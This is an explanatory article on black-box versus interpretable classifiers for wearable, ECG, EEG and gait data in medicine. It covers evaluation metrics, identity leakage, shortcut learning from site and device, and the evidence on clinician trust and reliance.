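# Black-box classifiers and interpretable alternatives in medical sensing: what clinicians can trust

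## From sensor recording to clinical judgement

Medical sensing uses devices such as motion sensors, cameras and electrodes to record the body so that a clinician can judge a patient's condition. Doctors have read some of these recordings by eye for more than a century. Classifiers built with machine learning now do part of the reading. A classifier is a program that sorts recordings into categories, giving each one a label such as "atrial fibrillation" or "leaned forward to make up for a weak arm". Classifiers differ in how they get from the recording to the label, and so in how much of the process a clinician can check.

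### What the sensors record

An inertial sensor is a small device that a patient wears on the wrist, trunk or leg. It contains an accelerometer, which measures acceleration along three axes, and usually a gyroscope, which measures how fast the device is turning. Kuschel, Vieluf and colleagues (2026) explain in *Explainable AI Using Inherently Interpretable Components for Wearable-based Health Monitoring* that the accelerometer registers the sum of a static part, from gravity, and a dynamic part, from movement. The gravity part makes the output easy to misread. A sensor on a hand lying still on a table reads 1 g, and turning the palm over changes how that 1 g divides among the axes even though the hand is still in the same place. Researchers use these sensors to measure gait, balance and tremor for the early diagnosis of Parkinson's disease, according to the systematic review *Evaluating the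 Utility of Wearable Sensors*.

*Adaptive Group-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Time-Series Rehabilitation Data* (Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of 31 patients with knee problems who wore eight sensors on their legs. Each sensor has six channels, so each recording contains 48 parallel signals. From these, the physiotherapist wants to learn only whether the patient squatted correctly, shifted weight onto the healthy leg, or put the injured leg in front.

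A depth camera measures the distance to each point in its view, and its software locates the body's joints many times a second. Ordinary video can now serve the same purpose. In *Markerless Motion Capture in Routine Clinical Upper Limb Assessments*, Unger, Lambercy and colleagues (2026) set up three webcams around the assessment table of a Swiss clinic and reconstructed arm movements from 47 routine sessions with 20 patients, who wore no markers. The therapists were scoring the Action Research Arm Test, which has 19 tasks, such as picking up blocks of different sizes. A patient gets 0 for failing to do any part of a task and 3 for doing it normally; a 2 means finishing it, but slowly or with difficulty. The score does not distinguish a patient whose joint will not move far enough from one whose whole movement is slow and effortful, because both can get a 2.

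The electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. Ten electrodes on the limbs and chest produce twelve voltage signals. In each signal, a heartbeat normally appears as a P wave when the upper chambers activate, then a QRS complex when the lower chambers activate, then a T wave when the lower chambers recover. Clinicians use the shape and spacing of these waves to diagnose rhythm disorders and heart attacks, check pacemakers and assess abnormal blood salt levels. For atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder that raises the risk of stroke, they look for missing P waves and completely irregular gaps between beats, as Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Wearable devices in atrial fibrillation*.

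Many smartwatches and rings rely on an optical pulse sensor instead of an ECG. A light-emitting diode shines into the skin and a detector measures how much light comes back, which varies with the volume of blood under the skin at each beat. This shows whether the pulse is irregular but cannot show a P wave, so Chen and colleagues treat an alert from such a sensor as preliminary until an ECG confirms it.

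The electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity, usually through electrodes on the scalp. A routine recording lasts 20 to 30 minutes, but intensive care units may record continuously. Neurologists use the EEG mainly to tell epileptic seizures from other events that look like them.

### One movement, two routes

Suppose a stroke patient lifts a cup from the table to the mouth, with an accelerometer on the wrist and a depth camera in front. A therapist watching this looks at a few features of the movement. Jose, Munoz-Novoa and Alt Murphy (2024), in *A Reliable and Valid Assessment of Upper Limb Movement Quality After Stroke*, included six of them in a rating scale for drinking from a glass: the time taken, smoothness, trunk displacement, shoulder flexion, elbow extension and grasp. They also measured 25 of their patients with a laboratory motion-capture system. On average,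 the task took 12.1 seconds with the affected arm, and the trunk moved 12.2 centimetres. The hand sped up and slowed down about 20 times, though the task requires only four such cycles. Much of the trunk movement is compensation, because a patient who cannot straighten the elbow far enough leans forward to reach the cup.

One way to get from a recording to a label is to feed the raw signal, the numbers as the sensor records them, straight into a neural network. *Enhancing rehabilitation in stroke survivors* (Tran, Chang and Lum, 2025) does this with data from wrist accelerometers worn by stroke survivors while they did laundry, shopped and worked in a kitchen. The researchers cut the signal into two-second pieces. Each piece holds 180 numbers, from 30 readings a second on three axes, and these are only rescaled before they enter the network. The early layers slide small filters along the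 piece, each of which responds to some local pattern in the numbers. Later layers combine the responses through thousands of adjustable weights. The output is a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the arm is doing something functional, such as reaching for a cup, rather than swinging during a walk. The researchers do not program the network to calculate an elbow angle or a hand speed.

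The second route puts measurements between the recording and the judgement. Lee, Siewiorek and colleagues (2020) took this route in *Opportunities of a Machine Learning-based Decision Support System for Stroke Rehabilitation Assessment*, for an exercise in which patients bring a cup to the mouth. They smoothed joint positions from a depth camera over five frames, then computed how far the elbow bends, how close the wrist comes to the head, the speed and jerkiness of the wrist and elbow, the elevation of the shoulder and the tilt of the spine. They summarised each quantity over the whole movement by its maximum, minimum, range, average and standard deviation.

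Features are quantities that someone computes from a signal and gives to a classifier. Some are physically meaningful, which means they describe a property of the body and have a unit or a clinical definition, such as the elbow angle in degrees. The system of Lee and colleagues uses its features to predict three scores, for range of motion, smoothness and compensation, on a scale from 0 to 2 that therapists helped to write. For compensation, 2 means none, 1 means it is noticeable in one joint, and 0 means it is noticeable in several. This system also uses a neural network to turn features into scores, so it differs from the wrist-sensor system in the inputs to the network.

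Motion sensor data can also be used in the second route. In *Machine Learning-Based Real-Time Detection of Compensatory Trunk Movements*, Gabler, Lhoste and colleagues (2026) put one sensor on the wrist and one on the trunk. From every half-second of signal, they computed features such as the forward tilt of the trunk and how closely trunk and wrist moved together. A large set of decision trees then used these features to detect whether the person was compensating. Research on heart recordings uses both routes too. Of the 108 studies in *Artificial intelligence in electrocardiogram interpretation for cardiovascular diagnosis and risk prediction*, a systematic review of work up to May 2026, 58 relied mainly on neural networks and 22 on hand-made features or older methods. Another 20 mixed approaches.

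### Training, labels and unseen patients

On either route, training uses examples to set the classifier's weights, which are its adjustable settings. A procedure runs a recording through the classifier, compares the output with a human expert's label, and adjusts the weights slightly to bring the output closer to the label. It repeats this over the whole collection of recordings many times.

Labelling the data takes a great deal of work. Tran and colleagues had three people independently watch the videos and mark every frame as functional or not, then used the majority label. Pairs of annotators agreed on 92.4% of frames on average. *Artificial Intelligence for Improving the Management of People With Epilepsy* reports that 17 specialists annotated 30,493 recordings for SCORE-AI, an EEG classifier. Experts do not always agree as well as Tran's annotators did. *Assessing the performance of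 artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* cites a kappa of 0.34 between pairs of EEG readers looking for seizures in large datasets. Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, with 0 for chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. A classifier's test result therefore measures how well it matches certain experts, and where those experts are unreliable, a mismatch may be their error.

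A classifier can also do well on its training examples by fitting their peculiarities, so developers test it on recordings they kept out of training. The measured accuracy can depend a good deal on how they divide the data. When Tran and colleagues trained and tested on different stretches of the same patient's recording, accuracy for the affected arm was 0.90. When they trained on all patients but one, tested on that one, and repeated this for each patient, accuracy was 0.79. Adding the signal from the other arm raised that to 0.88. The tests on left-out patients are the relevant ones for a clinic that wants to use a finished classifier on new patients.

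### Precision, recall, F1-score and AUROC

Accuracy, the share of outputs that are correct, can mislead when one label is rare. In an invented example, a therapist assesses 200 cup movements and finds compensation in 40 of them. A classifier also labels each movement.

| | Classifier: compensation | Classifier: no compensation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Therapist: compensation** | 30 | 10 | 40 |
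| **Therapist: no compensation** | 20 | 140 | 160 |
| **Total** | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The classifier is right 170 times out of 200, an accuracy of 0.85. But a program that answered "no compensation" every time would reach 0.80 and be useless. Precision and recall expose the difference:

- Precision is the share of the classifier's positive outputs that are right: 30 / 50 = 0.60.
- Recall is the share of the real positives that it finds: 30 / 40 = 0.75.
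- The F1-score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall): 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 = 0.67.

The F1-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which doctors know as positive predictive value and sensitivity. This mean lies closer to the lower of the two numbers, so a classifier needs to do well on both to score highly. Chen and colleagues report that irregular-pulse alerts in the Apple Heart Study, which followed 419,297 smartwatch wearers, had a precision of 84% when an ECG patch was recording at the same time. The study's investigators sent patches only to people who had received an alert, so they could not tell how many cases the watch had missed.

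All of these figures depend on a threshold. Most classifiers output a score, and someone has to choose the score above which a movement counts as "compensation". Raising the threshold usually reduces false alarms and increases misses. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The 40 positive and 160 negative movements above form 6,400 pairs. If the positive movement scored higher in 5,440 of them, the AUROC would be 0.85, compared with 0.5 for random scoring.

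A classifier's F1-score can fall sharply while its AUROC stays decent, as Gabler and colleagues found. They trained a model on ten healthy students whose arms were restricted with a brace or a resistance band to imitate the effects of a stroke. On students left out of training, the AUROC was above 0.93 and the F1-score, averaged over the model's three classes, was 0.80. On four patients with real neurological conditions, the AUROC was 0.78 and the F1-score 0.43. For one patient, nearly every movement the model flagged as compensation was compensation (precision 0.96), but it missed about nine-tenths of the compensation that occurred (recall 0.11). The model's scores still ranked the patients' movements fairly well, but the cut-off that worked for students did not suit the patients. Gabler and colleagues attribute this to differences in how patients move and how often they compensate, and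 to the difficulty of saying exactly when a compensation starts and stops.

### The argument for making classifiers followable

Many researchers in this field hold that good scores are not enough, and that clinicians must also be able to see how a classifier arrives at its output. Their reasoning comes down to five premises, the last of which is also its conclusion:

1. Clinicians cannot follow a classifier trained on raw signals.
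2. That is why they withhold trust from it.
3. Explanations, or physically meaningful features, let clinicians follow it.
4. Clinicians who can follow a classifier accept its right outputs and reject its wrong ones.
5. Their decisions therefore improve.

Premises 1 and 2 usually appear together. *FM-FoG* (2025), which presents a wearable system for predicting when a patient's walking will freeze, acknowledges that its model is a black box, meaning that users cannot follow how it gets from input to output. It adds that this may limit adoption, since clinicians typically want explainable predictions before they trust a system. Lee and colleagues describe how a therapist might lose that trust. Because patients move in very different ways, a model will eventually misjudge a new patient. A therapist who disagrees with an assessment and gets no explanation for it may abandon the system, even though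 its other predictions are valuable.

Premise 3 covers two remedies. One is to leave the classifier unchanged and explain its output afterwards. Kuschel and colleagues, whose work includes seizure detection, take this approach and consider explanation necessary both for checking what a model has learned and for building trust in it. The other is to give the classifier measurements that clinicians already understand. *BioGait-VLM* (2026) describes a model that assesses walking from video and from body measurements written out as text. According to the paper, the measurements turn a black-box classifier into "a transparent, evidence-based clinical assistant".

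Papers seldom state premise 4 explicitly. *The Role of Explainable AI in Revolutionizing Human Health Monitoring* (Alharthi, Alqurashi et al., 2024), for instance, calls transparency crucial for improving trust and outcomes in a sentence that doesn't explain how the two are connected. For the cup movements in the table, a therapist who trusted the classifier completely would accept all 200 of its verdicts, including the 20 false alarms and the 10 misses. To do better than the classifier, the therapist has to overrule it more times on those 30 errors than on the 170 correct verdicts. According to premise 4, being able to follow the classifier makes this possible.

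## Why a classifier trained on raw signals is opaque

According to Premise 1, clinicians cannot follow a classifier trained on raw signals. A person may be unable to follow a classifier because its maker keeps the model secret, the computation is too large to work through, or the inputs mean nothing to them. Each of these three problems needs a different solution.

### Secrecy, size and unreadable inputs

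A program can be secret and still be simple. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A proprietary program had labeled these images for disease by searching radiologists' reports with hand-written rules. A doctor could probably follow those rules if the owner published them.

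Publishing a neural network helps readers much less. *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning* (Aggul, 2026) compares four networks for reading EEG, with between 1,730 and 227,667 adjustable weights. A reader could in principle work through the smallest one by hand, but would get a probability without a reason for it. Aggul also tested a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. Its 252 inputs are named quantities, such as the strength of the alpha rhythm at one electrode, and a neurologist can read any single branch of a tree. But the forest has 300 trees, with no limit on their depth, and nobody can keep them all in mind.

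Raw motion signals are hard to interpret even before a classifier processes them. *WaveFoG* (2026), a system for detecting freezing of gait in people with Parkinson's disease, takes in 2.5 seconds of accelerometer data at a time. Each window has 320 time points in eight channels: acceleration along three axes, its overall size, and the change in each of these from one reading to the next. If a model for these 2,560 numbers were small enough to print on one page, a therapist might read that it adds 0.3 times the forward acceleration at reading 143. But reading 143 could fall in any part of a step, depending on when the window started, and how much of its value is gravity depends on how the sensor sits on the body. The therapist could follow the arithmetic and still not know how it relates to walking.

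Motion sensing differs from most other medical uses of machine learning because clinicians cannot check a model's output by looking at the raw signal. A radiologist can look at the same X-ray that the model received. Cardiologists read ECGs every day, although *ECG for laboratory values* (2026) points out that this takes specialised knowledge and a good deal of time, and neurologists read EEG traces by eye. These specialists cannot follow a neural network's computation any better than a therapist can, but they can compare its output with the recording. Nobody can see a patient leaning forward in six channels from a wrist sensor. The people who labelled the wrist recordings of Tran and colleagues worked from video.

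Whether a clinician can read a recording also depends on what the classifier is meant to detect or predict. In *Artificial intelligence in electroencephalography analysis for epilepsy diagnosis and management*, Wang, Yuan and Jing (2025) distinguish systems that help doctors find what they already look for from systems that search for patterns too subtle for people to see, for instance to forecast seizures. A neurologist can check the trace to confirm that a seizure is under way, but may find nothing visible there to support a forecast. Premise 1 therefore holds most fully for motion sensors. For ECG and EEG, it holds to the extent that the output goes beyond what a trained reader can see.

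### How a classifier can score well by recognising the patient

When nobody can see what a classifier responds to, a high test score may have little to do with disease. One cause is identity leakage, in which the classifier learns to recognise the people in the dataset.

Researchers usually cut long recordings into short windows and treat each window as a separate example. Suppose they have 100 windows from each of ten patients, five of whom have Parkinson's disease.

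1. A program shuffles the 1,000 windows, then puts 800 into the training set and 200 into the test set. Each patient has about 80 windows in training and 20 in the test.
2. During training, the classifier picks up what each patient's windows look like and which label goes with them. All of patient 3's windows have the label "Parkinson's".
3. In the test, a new window from patient 3 resembles the 80 from training, so the classifier outputs "Parkinson's" and is right.
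4. The same thing works for the other nine patients. The score can reach 200 out of 200 even if the classifier has learned nothing about the disease.
5. An eleventh patient comes to the clinic. The classifier outputs the label of whichever earlier patient this one most resembles, and is right about half the time.

If the researchers instead train the classifier on all the data from eight of the patients and test it on the other two, its score falls to roughly what it would be on a new, eleventh patient.

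Overlapping windows make the leak worse. If each window has length L and starts s readings after the one before, neighbouring windows share (L − s)/L of their readings. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) gives the example of 700-reading windows that start one reading apart and so share 99.86% of their readings. A random split then tests the classifier mostly on near-copies of its training data.

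Recognising people takes little information. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, imagine a classifier whose only input is walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor guide to disease in this group, since one healthy person is slower than one of the patients. But each person has a different speed, so randomly splitting their recordings into training and test sets gives 100% accuracy.

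Several research groups have run the comparison on real data, training the same kind of model under both ways of splitting:

- Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, reused two published neural networks. One received two-second pieces of raw EEG from 49 people with Alzheimer's dementia and 49 who had memory complaints but no measurable impairment. The other looked for seizures.
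- Aggul used the random forest described above on EEG from 121 children, half of them with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and 149 adults, two-thirds of them with Parkinson's.
- Cavallo, Romeo and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, recorded 1,600 movements in which 40 children, half of them autistic, reached for a bottle.
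- Saeb and colleagues had a model name the activity of 30 people carrying a phone, such as sitting or climbing stairs.
- *DeepArrhythmia* (2026) includes a test of an older network that sorts heartbeats in an ECG. One of its classes is the early beat that starts in or near the upper chambers.

| Study | Task | Measure | Windows, movements or beats split at random | People kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
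| Brookshire and colleagues | Alzheimer's dementia | Accuracy | 99.8% | 53.0% |
| Brookshire and colleagues | Seizures | Accuracy | 79.1% | 65.1% |
| Aggul | ADHD | Balanced accuracy | 95.6% | 61.0% |
| Aggul | Parkinson's | Balanced accuracy | 92.0% | 56.2% |
| Cavallo and colleagues | Autism | Accuracy | 100% | 75% |
| Saeb and colleagues | Daily activities | Accuracy | 98% | 91–93% |
| *DeepArrhythmia* | Early heartbeats | Recall | 90.0% | 9.7% |

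Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on patients and on healthy people, so guessing gives 50%. The Alzheimer's network did no better than guessing on new people. Cavallo and colleagues' classifier could still detect autism, but much less accurately than its perfect score had suggested. The drop is smaller for seizures and daily activities because everyone in those datasets contributes more than one label. Knowing whose window it is therefore does not reveal the label, although the signals from seizures or steps may still differ from person to person.

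### Why people are so easy to recognise

People walk distinctively enough for a computer to tell them apart. Horst, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining the Unique Nature of Individual Gait Patterns with Deep Learning*, had 57 healthy adults walk barefoot across a laboratory 20 times each. Infrared cameras tracked markers on the body to measure joint angles, and plates in the floor measured the force of each step. The researchers trained models to identify which of the 57 people took a given stride. Random guessing would be right less than 2% of the time. Every model using joint angles from the whole body was right at least 99.9% of the time, and the models using floor forces were right between 88.3% and 100% of the time.

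All 20 walks took place in one session, so some of this may reflect where the assessor placed the markers that day. But the floor plates need no markers, and the best model still made no mistakes with them. How well such a model would recognise someone a month later matters little for leakage, because a random split normally mixes windows from the same session.

Horst and colleagues' models used joint angles, which are physically meaningful. Aggul's forest and Cavallo and colleagues' classifier also used computed features, such as wrist speed and hand opening. Identity leakage can therefore also occur with readable measurements, so classifiers built on them need the same precautions as those trained on raw signals.

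Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, measured the leak by shuffling the diagnoses among participants while keeping all of each person's recordings under one label. In the example above, patient 3 might become "healthy" in all 100 windows. A classifier that had learned only about disease would then fall to an AUROC of 0.5, but one that recognises people would still succeed, because patient 3 has the same false label in training and in the test. With voice recordings from 22 phone users, the AUROC under shuffled diagnoses centred on 0.95, and it was no higher with the true diagnoses. With finger-tapping data from 22 people, the AUROC with the true diagnoses was higher than with nearly all the shuffled ones, so that classifier had learned something about Parkinson's too. The leak shrank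 when the researchers included more people, because larger groups are harder to tell apart.

The mistake is common. Saeb and colleagues found that almost half of the phone and wearable-sensor studies they reviewed used random splitting. Brookshire and colleagues found that 17 of 63 EEG studies had clearly avoided it.

Training and testing a model on the same person is sometimes legitimate, since a clinic may want to predict how one patient will do later. Saeb and colleagues recommend testing such a model on later recordings than those it was trained on. Random shuffling can inflate the score here too, because EEG segments recorded close together share slow drifts and changes in electrode contact, as *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) explains. The effect can be slight, though. In *fNIRSAtlas* (2026), which covers recordings of brain activity made with near-infrared light, average within-person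 accuracy across tasks was 59.9% with shuffled data and 58.6% with consecutive blocks, and four tasks accounted for most of the difference.

### Shortcuts from site, device and sensor placement

Even when no patient appears in both the training and test data, a model can learn shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but have no clinical connection with it. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* describes a skin-cancer model that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, and a hip-fracture model that used the make of the scanner.

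Zech and colleagues trained a network to find pneumonia in X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and the NIH. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new patients from the same systems but 0.815 on patients from Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so simply ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would score 0.861. A network could easily apply this rule, since one that the team trained to identify the hospital system was right for 99.95% of the NIH images. The researchers then built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between the two systems. When both systems had the same pneumonia rate, performance held up in Indiana. When the rates differed tenfold, the score rose on the original two systems but not in Indiana.

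The same thing can happen with walking data. Sifat, Akter and colleagues (2026), in *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization*, analysed 133 people who crossed a pressure-sensitive walkway at one of three sites. One site recorded 49 people with Parkinson's and no healthy people, another recorded 49 healthy people and no patients, and only the Seattle site recorded both. When no participant appeared in both the training and test data, a model using 159 gait features reached an AUROC of 0.882. Predicting from the site alone gave 0.955. Within Seattle, the gait model scored 0.668, and a model trained on the other two sites scored 0.576. Because Seattle had only 35 people, these two scores are very uncertain, and both are compatible with chance-level performance.

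Sifat and colleagues used logistic regression, which multiplies each named gait measurement by a weight and adds the results. Although this is among the easiest classifiers to follow, a clinician reading its weights would see ordinary properties of walking, with no sign that they indicated the site. Gait could indicate the site through age, for example, because participants at the healthy-only site were on average 13 years older than patients at the Parkinson's-only site.

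In a public contest to detect COVID-19 from sound, all the recordings with a low sample rate (30 in the cough data and 37 in the speech data) came from infected people. *A summary of the ComParE COVID-19 challenges* traces this to the early weeks of data collection, when the software accepted low-rate recordings. The organisers had discarded all the negative cases from that period because of an ambiguous survey question. A classifier could therefore identify these infections from the sound quality. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) compared audio classifiers with simple symptom checkers and found no evidence that the classifiers did better.

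In *PhysioTRACE*, Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues (2026) measured how much a classifier's performance can drop when it relies on how a signal was recorded. EEG voltages are measured relative to a reference, so the same brain activity produces a different trace when the reference changes. The team used recordings available with several different references, and trained a classifier on data in which the reference correlated with the diagnosis. When they reversed that correlation in the test, using the same recordings, the AUROC fell by 0.20 to 0.22. A classifier trained without the correlation was unaffected. They also tested whether ECG models relied on the recording device, and found that they did in two of three cases. In the third, device and diagnosis were barely correlated in the data.

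A portable device may record only one of the twelve signals, or leads, of a hospital ECG. *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer from hospital to point-of-care devices* (2026) compares eight models on both kinds of input. On one benchmark, the model ST-MEM scored 98.6 out of 100 with twelve leads, 71.6 with only lead II (right arm to left leg), and 8.7 with only lead I (arm to arm). Some loss is unavoidable because one lead contains less information than twelve. But another model, RELAY, still scored 80.3 with lead I, so most of ST-MEM's loss came from the model rather than the missing leads.

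### What testing can find without anyone understanding the model

These examples also support an argument against worrying about opacity. Aggul, Zech and colleagues, and the others found the faults by changing the test, without following the model's computation. On this view, a hospital should ask for results on new patients, at new sites and with its own devices, and doesn't need to examine how the model works inside. This approach works well for identity leakage, which stops inflating the score once the test contains only new people. It also works for shortcuts that exist only at the training hospital.

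Testing a classifier on data from other hospitals does not expose shortcuts that also work there. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on COVID-19-positive X-rays from one collection and COVID-19-negative X-rays from another, as many groups did early in the pandemic. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Maps of the image regions that mattered most to the networks highlighted the letters that mark left and right on the film, and swapping those letters between images changed the output. The remaining performance was not all due to signs of disease either. Networks could tell a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam equally well in both collections, and patients' positioning differed between infected and uninfected people in both. If such differences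 are also associated with infection at the new hospital, a network that relies on them can still score well there.

Treatment can create such a shortcut. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) examines chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A model that relies on the drain could do well at any hospital and still miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. A walking stick could be a similar shortcut in gait data. It would alter the signal at every clinic, and a classifier that relied on it would miss people with early disease who walk without one.

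Testing also covers only the conditions that someone thought to vary. When Mussabayeva and colleagues removed the part of the EEG representation that encoded the reference, the classifier stopped failing under the reversed link, but its scores on the ordinary tests did not change. Those tests, including one with a different reference, had not revealed the problem. The team could look for it only because they knew which reference each recording used.

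The number of people available is another limit. Aggul's Parkinson's data contained 17,056 windows from 149 people, and the best network's balanced accuracy could plausibly have been anywhere from 55% to 72%. Many rehabilitation datasets are much smaller.

Finally, a test result is an average. Thorough testing might show that the classifier is wrong on about 15% of the 200 cup movements in the earlier example, but the therapist would still not know whether the movement just recorded is one of the errors.

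## What trust means and why clinicians withhold it

According to premise 2, clinicians withhold trust from a classifier because they cannot follow its reasoning. What clinicians think of a system can differ from what they do with its output, so it helps to separate the two before testing this premise.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is an attitude, the clinician's view that a system is dependable, which researchers usually measure with rating scales. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's output, which they measure by counting decisions. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) takes this distinction from older research on trust in doctors and points out that using advice does not show that a person trusts its source. A therapist with a full waiting room might accept a classifier's score only because checking it takes too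 long.

*Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) argues that AI systems are not appropriate objects of trust on any familiar philosophical account, even if patients have to rely on them. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) does speak of trusting AI, but holds that a clinician needs sufficient reason to believe that the system is a trustworthy source of knowledge, and that opacity undermines that reason. Premise 2 is a similar claim, but it is about what clinicians actually do rather than what they have good reason to do, so it needs evidence from clinicians.

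More trust is not always better, because clinicians can over-rely on a system, which means following an output that is wrong. They can also make the opposite mistake and reject an output that is right. Clinicians with calibrated trust avoid both mistakes as far as possible by trusting the system more where it is reliable and less where it is not.

A system sorts 100 cases into two classes and is right in 80 of them. A clinician accepts or rejects each output. Because there are only two classes, rejecting a wrong output gives the right answer. At first the clinician accepts 90% of the right outputs and 40% of the wrong ones. The developer then adds an explanation to each output, and the rates rise to 95% and 70%.

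| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 72 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| **All outputs accepted** | **80** | **90** |
| **Correct final decisions** | **72 + 12 = 84** | **76 + 6 = 82** |

The clinician now accepts more of the system's outputs and would probably report trusting it more. But the explanations led to four more correct decisions when the system was right and six fewer when it was wrong.

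In general, let *p* be the share of outputs that are right, *a* the share of right outputs that the clinician accepts, and *b* the share of wrong outputs that the clinician accepts. The share of correct decisions is *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*). An explanation improves decisions only if *p* times the rise in *a* is greater than (1 − *p*) times the rise in *b*. With *p* at 0.8, a one-point rise in *a* offsets a four-point rise in *b*. The explanations in the example raised *a* by 5 points, enough to offset a 20-point rise in *b*, but *b* rose by 30 points.

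Lower trust can also lead to better decisions. If the explanations had made the clinician more sceptical, so that they accepted 85% of the correct outputs and 10% of the incorrect ones, they would have accepted only 70 outputs and made 86 correct decisions, but this would probably have counted as a failure on a trust questionnaire.

### What moves trust ratings

In *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, Ríos-Díaz (2026) gave 275 Spanish healthcare professionals 16 short scenarios about clinical AI, varying eight factors to test how they affected trust. Three factors concerned outcomes: the system's stated accuracy, the timing of the intervention and the patient's prognosis. The other five concerned the process: how familiar the interface was, whether the system provided explanations, whether the team agreed with it, whether someone supervised it and whether it was personalised.

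Familiarity had an effect of 0.71 on the trust ratings, team consensus 0.64 and explainability 0.63. Stated accuracy had an effect of only 0.10. The five process factors made up 80.3% of the total size of the effects, compared with 62.5% if all eight factors had mattered equally.

These results support part of premise 2, since the professionals gave higher ratings to systems that provided explanations. But a familiar interface raised ratings at least as much, and it does not help a clinician understand how a classifier reaches its result. Opacity seems to be one of several reasons for low trust. The size of each effect also depends on how widely the scenarios varied that factor, so we cannot use these results to rank the factors by their importance in a clinic.

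The study measured ratings, not behaviour, since no participant had to accept or reject an output and face the consequences. If reliance follows the same pattern as the ratings, clinicians might depend more on a mediocre system with a familiar screen than on an accurate one with a new screen.

When researchers ask clinicians directly what their trust depends on, clinicians emphasize accuracy. Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez, in *Towards HCXAI*, interviewed six healthcare professionals and collected questionnaires from 41. Clinical validation and algorithmic bias ranked above explainability as factors in trust. The professionals still consistently asked for explanations, but as support for using the system. *The Challenges of AI Applications in Health Care*, another interview study, calls accuracy and reliability the core prerequisites of trust and reports that trust drops sharply after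 any deviation in results.

Clinicians may care about accuracy but give little weight to an accuracy figure alone, which may come from the manufacturer and from patients unlike their own. Interviews with 22 healthcare professionals in *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* support this explanation over the possibility that clinicians overstate how much accuracy matters to them. Their trust depended on perceived accuracy, but also on local validation, endorsement by their institution and clarity about who is accountable.

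Surveys can overstate how much explanations affect clinicians' trust. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a study of acute care, 79% of respondents agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases trust, while only 47% agreed that AI systems provide reliable and accurate insights. The article presents this 32-percentage-point gap as a sign that trust depends on transparency, but a clinician could agree with the first statement however reliable they think AI is. The study's interviews are more informative. One nurse reported trusting AI "only 50%" and still going through the reasoning independently, which is closer to routine checking than to a refusal to use AI.

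### What clinicians ask for, and when

*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with psychologists at a Danish online clinic as they tried out a model on made-up patient records. The model uses a patient's questionnaire answers to estimate the probability that each of four treatments (for depression, panic disorder, social phobia and specific phobia) is the right one.

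The psychologists first worked out what the display meant, then considered what could go wrong, and only then decided whether to rely on the model and for which tasks. Three parts of the display helped them. Violin plots, whose width shows how the model's estimates are spread, made its uncertainty visible. A list of the answers that counted for and against each prediction resembled their own reasoning. Summary scores presented this information in a format they knew from clinical work.

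Even so, they would rely on the model only for low-risk work, such as screening before they interviewed the patient themselves, and only with safeguards such as a flag for suicide risk. They also wanted ongoing data on its performance.

Kelly and colleagues distinguish two kinds of trust, which helps to make sense of these requests. Intrinsic trust comes from seeing that a model's reasoning matches what its user expects. Extrinsic trust comes from evidence about its performance, such as a good validation study or a long record of correct outputs. Premise 2 is about intrinsic trust, but a clinician who cannot follow a classifier could still trust it extrinsically, as most people trust a thermometer.

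Intrinsic trust can also be misplaced. Sifat and colleagues' model used gait measurements that a physiotherapist would find sensible, but much of its score probably came from differences between recording sites.

Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed a mock-up of a prediction tool to 16 HIV care staff at a clinic in South Carolina, including four physicians and three pharmacists. The tool displays the risk that treatment will fail to control the virus. Here too, the staff used clinical indicators they already knew to interpret the predictions. But they considered patients' social circumstances central to their own judgement of risk, and they wanted predictions they could act on. Their trust was conditional and developed over time.

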